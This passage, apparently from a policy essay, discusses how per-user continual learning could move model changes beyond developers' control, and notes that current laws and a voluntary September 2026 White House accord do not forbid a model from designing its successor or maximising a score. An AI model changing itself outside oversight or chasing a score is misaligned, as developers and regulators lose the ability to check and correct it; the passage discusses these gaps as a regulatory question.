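If each user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend warns that this would weaken rules for companies as well as rules for models, because important changes would happen after a model had left the company's control. One option he raises is to regulate how developers let their models change.

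None of these laws forbids a model from designing its successor, receiving a reward for novelty or maximising a score, and neither does the White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check some of the eight properties if a company granted enough access, but the accord doesn't oblige any company to build a system that has them.
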